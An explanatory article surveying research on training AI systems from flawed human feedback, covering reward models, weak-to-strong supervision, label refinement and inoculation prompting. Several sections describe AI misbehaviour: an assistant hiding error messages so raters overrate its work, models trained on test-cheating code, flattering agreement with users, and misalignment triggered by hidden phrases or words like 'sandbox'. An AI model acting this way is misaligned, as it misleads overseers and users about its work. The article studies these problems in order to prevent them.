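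Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, argues that the main difficulty in inferring what people want is modelling human error. Given a complete list of what a person would do in every situation, a machine could imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it would also need to know which actions were mistakes. Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but accurate predictions of what a person will do don't identify the mistakes. Christiano accepts that simple models of error can work for narrow tasks such as driving between two places, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He expects a full model of human error to be about as hard to write as a full model of human behaviour.

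### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases instead of relying on a model of them. They used simulated people so that they would know the true goals. These people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping into a penalty. Each of the six types had a second version that also made random errors.

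The network took a map and a set of rewards and predicted the person's moves. The researchers trained it on 8,000 examples of behaviour and used it to infer the rewards. They then calculated what share of the maximum true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

| What the program assumed or knew | When the person planned perfectly | Average over all 12 types |
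|---|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| People make only random errors | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of the examples | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| People plan almost perfectly (the network started there and then adjusted) | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| Nothing | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the network also had known rewards or a sensible starting point. The last row supports Christiano's argument. For people who planned perfectly, the network with no starting assumption learned almost nothing about the goals, yet it predicted 72.4 per cent of moves in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network that started from near-perfect planning.

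Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a network that only approximates planning. An exact planning program that assumed perfect planning recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward when that assumption was true, and it also beat the learned planners on all the biased types without random errors. But with random errors it sometimes recovered less than 10 per cent, and it averaged only 71.9 per cent over all 12 types. The comparison therefore shows that approximation reduced performance, but not that assuming a simple bias is safer in general. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks, whereas each simulated person had the same bias in all of them.

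### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models more often ask people to compare outputs than watch what they do. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters choose the better of two outputs, and developers train a *reward model* to give higher scores to the outputs that raters prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. The reward model normally assumes Boltzmann rationality. If G(A) and G(B) are the values of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is

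1 / (1 + e^(−(G(A) − G(B)))).

Unlimited comparisons are then enough to recover the difference in value between any two outputs. Only a constant added to every value remains unknown, and it does not affect which output is best. This recovery is possible because the formula assumes that raters know what they are judging and make only random errors.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In its main example, an assistant installs one software package and can then try to install another, either normally or with a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only a log. If the log does not mention the second package, the rater considers it equally likely that the assistant did not try to install it and that it tried, failed and hid the error.

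| What happened to the second package | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed successfully | 11 | success | 11 |
| Failed, error visible | −4 | error | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | −5 | nothing | −2 |
| Assistant did not try | 1 | nothing | −2 |

The rater values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. If the installation succeeds half the time, leaving errors visible is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and hiding them is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3. But hiding errors appears to the rater to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so training favours it. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation* because the behaviour makes raters overestimate the result. Their definition does not require an intent to deceive.

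In this example, the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors once the rater attributes more than five sixths of silent logs to hidden failures. But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time and the rater attributes 90 per cent of silent logs to hidden failures. The assistant should not try, which is worth 1, but the rater sees a silent log and values it at −4.4. An attempt with visible errors is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because the log shows that nothing was hidden. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

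Lang and colleagues prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, and the behaviour that looks best to raters is not the best behaviour, then it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In their simulations, the switch between hiding and showing errors came exactly where the theory predicted. The raters were artificial, but the paper cites other experiments in which language models learned to mislead people who had little time to check the models' work.

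### When knowing raters' beliefs is enough

In an early experiment with human feedback, raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved because they thought it was holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this case to explain a possible correction. If designers know what the raters believed, they can treat the approval as evidence that holding the ball is good, rather than that placing the hand in front of it is good. The raters' beliefs then act as a forward model of the ratings.

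Even an exact forward model may leave values undetermined. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. If raters consider the two equally likely, their feedback depends only on the average of the two values. The ratings would fit a value of 10 for success either way, but they would also fit 20 with the command and 0 without it. A system trained on the second pair would use the command every time. When Lang and colleagues gave their program the rater's exact beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, compared with none for ordinary training. In the fourth it still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings had not determined the values in that case either.

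Lang and Forré give a condition under which a person's values can be identified from flawed ratings. They describe each output by a list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid and whether it has a security flaw. An output's true value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The rating is the same sum, calculated from the features the rater believes are present. If designers know both the true and the believed features, the ratings determine the value of any possible output whose true features are a weighted sum of the feature lists raters believed they saw.

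Suppose a rater gives 5 points to a valid program and overlooks its security flaw. If the rater never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a reward model that favours them would fit perfectly. Now suppose the rater notices a flaw in another valid program and gives it −3. If v is the value of being valid and s the value of a security flaw, then

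v = 5 and v + s = −3, and so s = −8.

The first program also has a flaw, so its true value is 5 − 8 = −3, although the rater gave it 5. Raters therefore do not have to judge every output correctly, but they must sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters. A prior can replace some of this evidence. If designers already know that one feature is exactly as bad as another is good, they need to learn only one of the two values.

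These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Designers have to know that the first program has a flaw, in which case they could simply tell the rater. The method would be more useful if a machine could recognise the features and predict what raters miss. Lang and Forré suggest using a powerful language model's internal representations for the true features. For the raters' beliefs, they suggest telling the model to think like a typical rater, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They have not tested this, and call the simulation of raters' beliefs the most speculative part. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when the values are identifiable. But if the simulated rater noticed flaws that real raters miss, the program would treat the real raters' approval as evidence that those flaws are acceptable.

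Even raters who see everything a system did can misjudge what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the short road saves 10 minutes and a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. The short road is better for a car that crashes on it once in 1,000 trips, but much worse for one that crashes once in 20. A rater who overestimates the car's skill may approve a successful drive along the cliff, which trains a car that crashes often to keep taking that road. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing what human raters believed about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Developers could therefore improve some ratings by telling raters accurately what the system can do.

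### Measured errors in preference data

Reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to whether it is correct, according to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024). The paper attributes much of this to raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge the answers.

The shift argument implies that developers cannot tell from comparisons alone how much of raters' preference for longer answers is an error. If raters choose the longer of two answers 62 per cent of the time, the formula above scores longer answers half a point higher, whether or not they are better. To measure the error, developers need reference data, such as pairs of answers that experts have checked carefully.

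*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes estimating how well each rater's judgements are likely to match their true preferences, and adjusting the formula accordingly. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, this produced reward models that rewarded factual accuracy more. The method should work best when some raters are much more reliable than others. If even the best-informed raters mistake length for quality, giving them more weight will not remove the error.

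In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured what a reward model learned from 160,800 public comparisons meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label each text for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature changed the reward model's score. Other things being equal, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, and eloquent texts scored 0.81 points higher than less eloquent ones, although eloquence was not an intended value. Eloquence had already added 1.40 points before the model was trained on these comparisons, so this dataset did not create the preference. When the researchers rewrote texts in a more positive tone, the reward model's preferences became more likely to differ from the raters'.

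Even on the comparisons used to train it, the reward model scored the text that the rater had rejected higher 26 per cent of the time. Not all of these disagreements are necessarily the model's errors, because some of the raters' choices may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where it had disagreed with them both times. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreements are partly due to ambiguous or noisy comparisons. But the two models may also be making the same mistakes, as language models that label texts often do.

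### Ratings as evidence and as decisions

It makes sense to correct raters' errors only if there is something for them to be wrong about. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They may apply the designers' own views to new cases, provide evidence about a fact, or make decisions on behalf of the public. Each role calls for different raters, questions and checks:

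| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' views | people who will judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | as noise around the designers' view |
| Provide evidence about a fact | people who know the subject | Given what you know, is this answer true? | as a sign that some raters are wrong |
| Decide for the public | a random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | as a real difference, to settle by a fair procedure |

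Designers can overrule raters who misapply the designers' own policy. If the raters are providing evidence, designers should take their ratings into account but may correct for known errors. If the raters have authority to decide, their choice gives designers a reason to follow it even when the designers disagree. Coyne does not think a lone rater has such authority, which would require a representative group and an organisation that had agreed to accept the group's decisions.

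Community standards are a special case because what the community thinks is itself a fact, so raters who disagree about a joke can still provide accurate evidence about the community. To learn how many people find the joke offensive, designers need a representative sample and should keep the percentage, not just the majority's answer.

Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and putting each to the people suited to answer it. Developers could ask experts whether a medical answer is correct, and ask a representative group how cautious such answers should be. The group's decision would still depend on what its members believed. If they voted for less caution because they had not seen the system's mistakes, designers could show them the mistakes and ask again, which would respect their authority more than adjusting their votes.

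The same distinction applies to length. If raters choose longer answers because they enjoy the extra detail, that is a preference, and correcting for it would make the system serve them less well. If they choose longer answers because they assume those are more accurate, that is a factual mistake that designers can correct. Designers can't tell these cases apart by asking only which answer is better, but they could ask about accuracy and enjoyment separately and check the accuracy ratings against the facts.

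## Language models trained on weaker or flawed answers

For some tasks, such as judging a very long program, even experts can't reliably write or recognise a correct answer, so developers may have to train language models on answers that are often wrong. A model's earlier training can make up for some of these errors. Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, which is called *pretraining*, and then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of examples. If the model has already learned how to do a task during pretraining, the examples only have to indicate which task the developers want, and flawed examples may be good enough for that.

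### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested this idea by using small language models to supervise large ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and the small models stood in for the people. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
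2. Use the supervisor to label new examples, and fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the student's ceiling.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was 56.6 per cent accurate. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2 per cent, and that student's ceiling was 74.9 per cent, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 42 per cent of the gap. A less capable student reached 60.7 per cent, but its ceiling was 63.7 per cent, so it recovered 58 per cent of its gap. This percentage measures how much of a student's own ability the training brought out, so a less accurate student can score higher.

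The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense | over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | more recovered |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | less recovered |
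| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, and almost never over 20% | little change |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, although training rewarded them only for matching the supervisors' labels. Results were weakest on the task most relevant to training on human ratings, where students made the same kind of prediction as reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably work poorly for models more capable than people unless researchers improved it.

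The yes-or-no questions were a favourable case because pretraining had evidently taught the largest models most of what they needed. Given five correct examples in a prompt, those models could answer many of the questions about as well as they could after fine-tuning. Pretraining text also contains many good answers by people, but it has no examples of abilities that no person has. Burns and colleagues warn that those abilities may be harder to bring out.

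### Copying the supervisor's errors

A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly makes all the same mistakes and recovers none of the gap. The students in these experiments copied some but not all of the mistakes, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered on the yes-or-no questions by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels.

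Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty learning the errors of smaller models. To test whether the type of error matters, they made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest texts, students learned them quickly. In an extreme test, the researchers included the supervisor's answer in every question, so the student could match its training labels by copying that answer. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

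They also tried to discourage copying by training the student partly on its own answers. If w is the supervisor's probability of "yes" and s is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", the training target is

(1 − α)w + αs,

where α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and the student's answer is "no". The target is then 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5 per cent, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the yes-or-no questions from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The method works when the student's own answers are better than the supervisor's, but it would also strengthen any mistakes that the student had learned in pretraining.

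Using a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that supervised it, helped with chess but brought little or no improvement on the other tasks. None of the methods worked everywhere.

### Which errors a student drops

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a student can do better than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common ones: the student can represent more, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has learned all the supervisor's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points instead to differences in what the two models have learned. Because of these differences, a student that is 60 per cent accurate can reach 75 per cent when trained by a supervisor that is 70 per cent accurate.

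The mathematics is simplest for a student that predicts a number from a fixed list of features and minimises squared error. Any error in the supervisor's labels then has a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they cannot. With enough examples, the student copies the first part exactly and drops the second. Let C be the average square of the copied part and D that of the dropped part. Let A be the squared error that the student would have even with correct labels. Then

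supervisor's squared error = C + D
student's squared error = C + A.

The student does better than its supervisor if D is larger than A. Li and Cai point out that the most accurate supervisor may not produce the best student, because a large error does no harm if the student drops it. In one of their simulations, where errors had a regular structure, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34.

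The improvement can be large in theory. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so a tenfold drop in the supervisor's error reduces the student's a hundredfold. They also find conditions under which the improvement is smaller or absent.

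#### Two targets that fit the same labels

In Li and Cai's coin-flip example from the first section, u, z and v are coin flips, each +1 or −1. Source 1 labels each input 2u + z + v, and source 2 labels it −2u + z − v. The target is u/2 + v or its negative, and the student can represent only u and z.

A student trained on source 1 drops v and learns 2u + z. Because the flips are independent, the average square of any such sum is the sum of its squared coefficients. If the target is u/2 + v, then

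source 1's error is 1.5u + z, with an average square of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25
the student's error is 1.5u + z − v, with an average square of 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25.

The source was right about v, so the student does worse by dropping it. If the target is −u/2 − v, the source's error is 2.5u + z + 2v, and the student does better by dropping v. These are the squared errors in all the cases:

| | Target u/2 + v | Target −u/2 − v |
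|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on source 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Source 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on source 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on an equal blend | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student trained on the best blend | 2 | 2 |

The best single source is source 1 for the first target and source 2 for the second, but the inputs and labels are identical in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from them which to use. Picking the source that the student improves on most is not reliable either. For the first target, a student trained on source 2 improves on it by 3 points but still has almost twice the error of one trained on source 1. Without correct labels, an equal blend is the safest choice. Its error is a quarter of a point above the best possible for either target, and Li and Cai prove that no weighting of the sources can guarantee a smaller gap.

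A few correct labels are enough to settle the choice. Write f for the target, and s₁ and s₂ for what the student learns from each source. The difference between the two students' squared errors is

E[s₁²] − E[s₂²] − 2E[f(s₁ − s₂)].

The developer knows s₁ and s₂. Both have an average square of 5, and s₁ − s₂ is 4u, so the difference is −8E[fu]. The only unknown is the average product of the correct label and u, which is ½ for the first target and −½ for the second. With 16 randomly chosen correct labels, the estimate of this average is typically off by about a quarter, which is usually enough to tell the two targets apart. (If the labels contain no random error and only these two targets are possible, one label is enough.)

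By the same method, the student's improvement over source 1 is 1 − 2E[fv], which depends on a different average. A developer could therefore know which source is better for training a student without knowing whether to train one at all.

Random samples of correct labels can miss rare inputs. If the choice depends on a kind of input that makes up one in 1,000, 500 random labels have a 61 per cent chance of including none. Li and Cai's results also apply only to students that fit a fixed list of features, and all their experiments use artificial data. Fine-tuning a whole language model can change its features, so their equations may describe it only roughly.

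### When the student's advantage disappears

Students still do worse than models trained on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that this gap persists across later studies and that confidently wrong labels can be especially harmful when new examples differ from those the supervisor was trained on.

#### Misleading backgrounds

A supervisor may rely on a clue that usually accompanies the right answer, such as a pasture in a photograph of a cow. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study what happens when a few photographs break this pattern, such as one of a cow in a desert. They vary the share of these photographs separately in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels for the student.

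In the theoretical model, the student always does better than the supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not do better even with unlimited labels. Experiments on four collections of photographs showed a similar pattern. When the supervisor had seen few unusual photographs, the student's advantage shrank as the researchers added more of them to the student's data. Balancing a dataset is a standard way to reduce a model's reliance on backgrounds, but here it may have given the student more of the photographs that the supervisor labelled badly.

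Liu and colleagues retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the labels less heavily. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 combinations of models and settings. In some of these settings, selecting examples this way helped partly because it removed unusual photographs. The researchers trained only a final classifier on top of fixed image networks, so language models might behave differently.

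#### Training for too long

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student can correct its supervisor's labels and then lose the correction. In the paper's model, each image contains an easy clue, a hard clue or both. For example, a dog's face might be easy to learn and its tail hard. The supervisor can use only the easy clue, so it guesses when an image shows only a tail. If a tenth of the images are like this, about 5 per cent of the labels are wrong.

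When an image shows both a face and a tail, the supervisor usually labels it correctly because of the face. The student can learn from these images what a tail means, and then classify tail-only images correctly despite their unreliable labels. Its error on new images is then close to zero, although its predictions still differ from many of the wrong labels it trained on. If training continues until the student matches every label, it memorises irrelevant details of the mislabelled images, and its error on new images rises almost to the supervisor's level.

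The student in this model has no earlier training. It can correct the labels because the same clue appears both in images that the supervisor can classify and in images that it can't. The proof by Oh and colleagues requires a large share of images to contain both clues.

#### Blind spots

If the supervisor's answers never depend on a feature that matters, the student may not learn to use it either. Suppose the target is u + v, but the supervisor cannot detect v and labels each example with u alone. A student that could have learned u + v from correct labels will learn only u from these, because v has no relation to them.

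Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Makes a Strong Model?* how a student can filter out the random errors left by a supervisor's training. In their linear model, the student then comes close to what the supervisor would have learned without that noise. Filtering helps, but it does not supply information that the supervisor's features lack. That information would have to come from the student's earlier training or from other data.

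Developers could avoid wrong labels by training only on questions that people can answer, but the model may not apply what it learns to harder ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved overall but not on the hardest puzzles.

### Improving the flawed answers

*Iterative label refinement* starts from flawed answers and gradually replaces them with better ones. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt introduced it in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025). They simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and with people who had little time. The method repeats these steps:

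1. Fine-tune a model on the current answers.
2. Use the model to propose new answers to the same questions.
3. Ask a judge, who may be unreliable, to compare each new answer with the current one.
4. Replace answers when the judge prefers the new ones, and fine-tune again on the revised collection.

Having a judge choose between the current and proposed answers to each question can make the collection more accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of the current answers and 70 per cent of the proposed ones are correct, with independent errors. Both answers are then correct for 42 per cent of the questions, and exactly one is correct for 46 per cent. If the judge picks the correct answer for 70 per cent of the latter, the revised collection will be 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.46, or about 74 per cent correct.

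Developers more often use such comparisons to train a model directly towards the preferred answers. Ye and colleagues found that, with unreliable supervision, direct training did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, while refinement did better on mathematics, programming and safely following instructions. One likely reason is that direct training can keep pushing a model towards answers the judge wrongly prefers, whereas in refinement the judge can only choose between an existing answer and one the model produced after ordinary fine-tuning.

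Refinement still depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge picked the correct answer only 30 per cent of the time for some kind of question, the share of correct answers to those questions would fall from 60 to 56 per cent.

### Asking for the flaw during training

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the flawed answers as they are and changes the questions. Two groups developed it independently in 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the following example. A developer wants a model to write good programs, but the training solutions cheat. Each one returns a fixed value that passes the test shown in the question and fails all others. The developer then takes these steps:

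1. Write an instruction that asks for the flaw, such as a request for code that passes only the test shown.
2. Add the instruction to every training question, without changing the solutions.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when using the model.

Training on the ordinary questions teaches the model to cheat when someone asks for a program, while training on the changed questions teaches it to cheat when someone asks it to cheat, which is much less harmful. In the terms of the first section, the instruction to cheat accounts for the systematic error, so the model can learn the rest of the answer separately.

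#### The experiments

Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on cheating solutions. For two of the four instructions they tried in training, the model later wrote more correct programs than it had before fine-tuning. It could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating solutions. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a request for lowercase letters, worked much less well.

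They found similar results with other flaws. In a set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high score, and an instruction that described this pattern made the model rely on it less. A third dataset contained only correct solutions to maths problems, each followed by praise for the user, so models learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Asking for praise reduced the praise but not the agreement. In the fourth test, instructions to write a mean reply made a model trained on rude online arguments less rude.

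In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without them. No training answer was in English capitals or in lowercase Spanish, so the model must have learned from earlier training that language and capitalisation can vary separately.

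Tan and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow flaw makes a model harmful in unrelated ways. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing hostility towards people. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this effect for three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was later removed, probably because the instruction described malice in general and not insecure code.

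#### Why it works

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flaw less surprising. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, so if the instruction already makes the flaw probable, there is little pressure to change the model's general behaviour. In one test, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against speaking Spanish, although it does not mention the language. In a similar test with a character called Alice, who used capitals, the effect was weaker.

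Wichers and colleagues give an approximate formula. For any trait, the level under an ordinary prompt after training is

level before training + k × (level in the training answers − level that the instruction already produces).

The number k measures how much of the change carries over from the training prompt to the ordinary one, and in their tests it was close to 1. Here is an example with k = 1 and traits scored from 0 to 100:

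| | Flaw | Wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, before training | 10 | 20 |
| Training answers | 90 | 80 |
| With the instruction, before training | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary prompt, after training with the instruction | 20 | 80 |

The flaw rises by only 10 points because the instruction had already produced most of it, while the wanted trait rises by the full 60. But if the instruction also raised the wanted trait to 70 before training, that trait would gain only 10 points and end at 30. Wichers and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they tried to teach a model empathy from answers that were also playful. Asking the model for playful answers also made its answers more empathetic, so it learned neither trait. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity worked well.

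The formula also suggests choosing the instruction that produces the most of the flaw before training, since it should protect best. This was a useful guide in four of the five cases tested, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. It failed for the model that learned to cheat at programming, because that model did not yet follow instructions and never cheated on request. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions to give harmful advice also often failed to produce any, perhaps because the models refused.

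### Later tests of inoculation

Inoculation can remove the wanted trait along with the flaw. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares several versions of the method on three open models. In one test, models kept these shares of the wanted trait:

| Training method | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Ordinary inoculation | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| Stratified inoculation | 96% | 77% | 49% |
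| Inoculation with an invented word | 99% | 89% | 49% |

Ordinary inoculation reduced the flaw's leakage into normal use by about two thirds or more in Qwen and Gemma, but not at all in OLMo. Stratified inoculation, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), reduced it more in all three. This method adds clean examples to the training data and gives them different prompts. Some are neutral, some are unrelated statements, and others are requests for the opposite of the flaw. The model can then learn to associate the flaw only with the original instruction. The invented word also worked well in this test, but it failed on maths problems like those Wichers and colleagues used.

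#### Prompts that bring the flaw back

An inoculated model may have learned the flaw without showing it under ordinary prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models were more likely than uninoculated ones to produce the flaw on request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Other system prompts, including a harmless one, could bring back misaligned answers that a test using only the default prompt would have missed.

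*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at a stage between pretraining and the final training, with an invented word in the instructions. On questions like those in training, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 under the default prompt. It rose to 0.51 when the prompt contained the word "quarantine", 0.43 with "simulation" and 0.38 with "sandbox". Negating the original instruction often brought the flaw back too. Programmers use "sandbox" and "simulation" in ordinary requests, so users could trigger the flaw by accident.

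*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further training step as a remedy. Researchers collect the inoculated model's answers to ordinary prompts, then train it to give the same answers when the inoculation instruction is present. The ordinary answers must already be good, and developers must still check whether other phrases bring back the flaw.

The two original papers tested only fine-tuning on fixed answers, not reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues cite work in which a similar change to the prompts made models exploit flawed rewards less in reinforcement learning.

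#### When nobody knows the flaw in advance

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers must know about a flaw before they can ask for it. Adding instructions to every example as a precaution did little harm in their tests on clean data, although one model became worse at following instructions. But an instruction about the wrong flaw gave little protection. In the restaurant reviews, describing a pattern in food or shoe size worked much less well than describing the real pattern in ambiance.

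A general description can sometimes be enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a secret trigger phrase in the question, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model became misaligned whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers largely prevented this with an instruction that did not name the phrase but stated that the assistant was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared. They did not need to know which examples contained the phrase, but they had to suspect that a hidden trigger existed. Instructions that mentioned only evil or only unusual behaviour were much less effective.

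*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes describing how someone evaluated each answer instead of what is wrong with it. For example, a developer might record that one program passed a single test and another passed a careful review, then ask the trained model for a program that would pass a careful review. Developers usually know how they checked an answer even if they don't know what they missed. The model must still infer how answers improve under better checks, and if every check overlooks the same flaw, the descriptions won't teach it to avoid that flaw. The paper reports only two small experiments, which it presents as initial evidence that such descriptions can change a model's behaviour.
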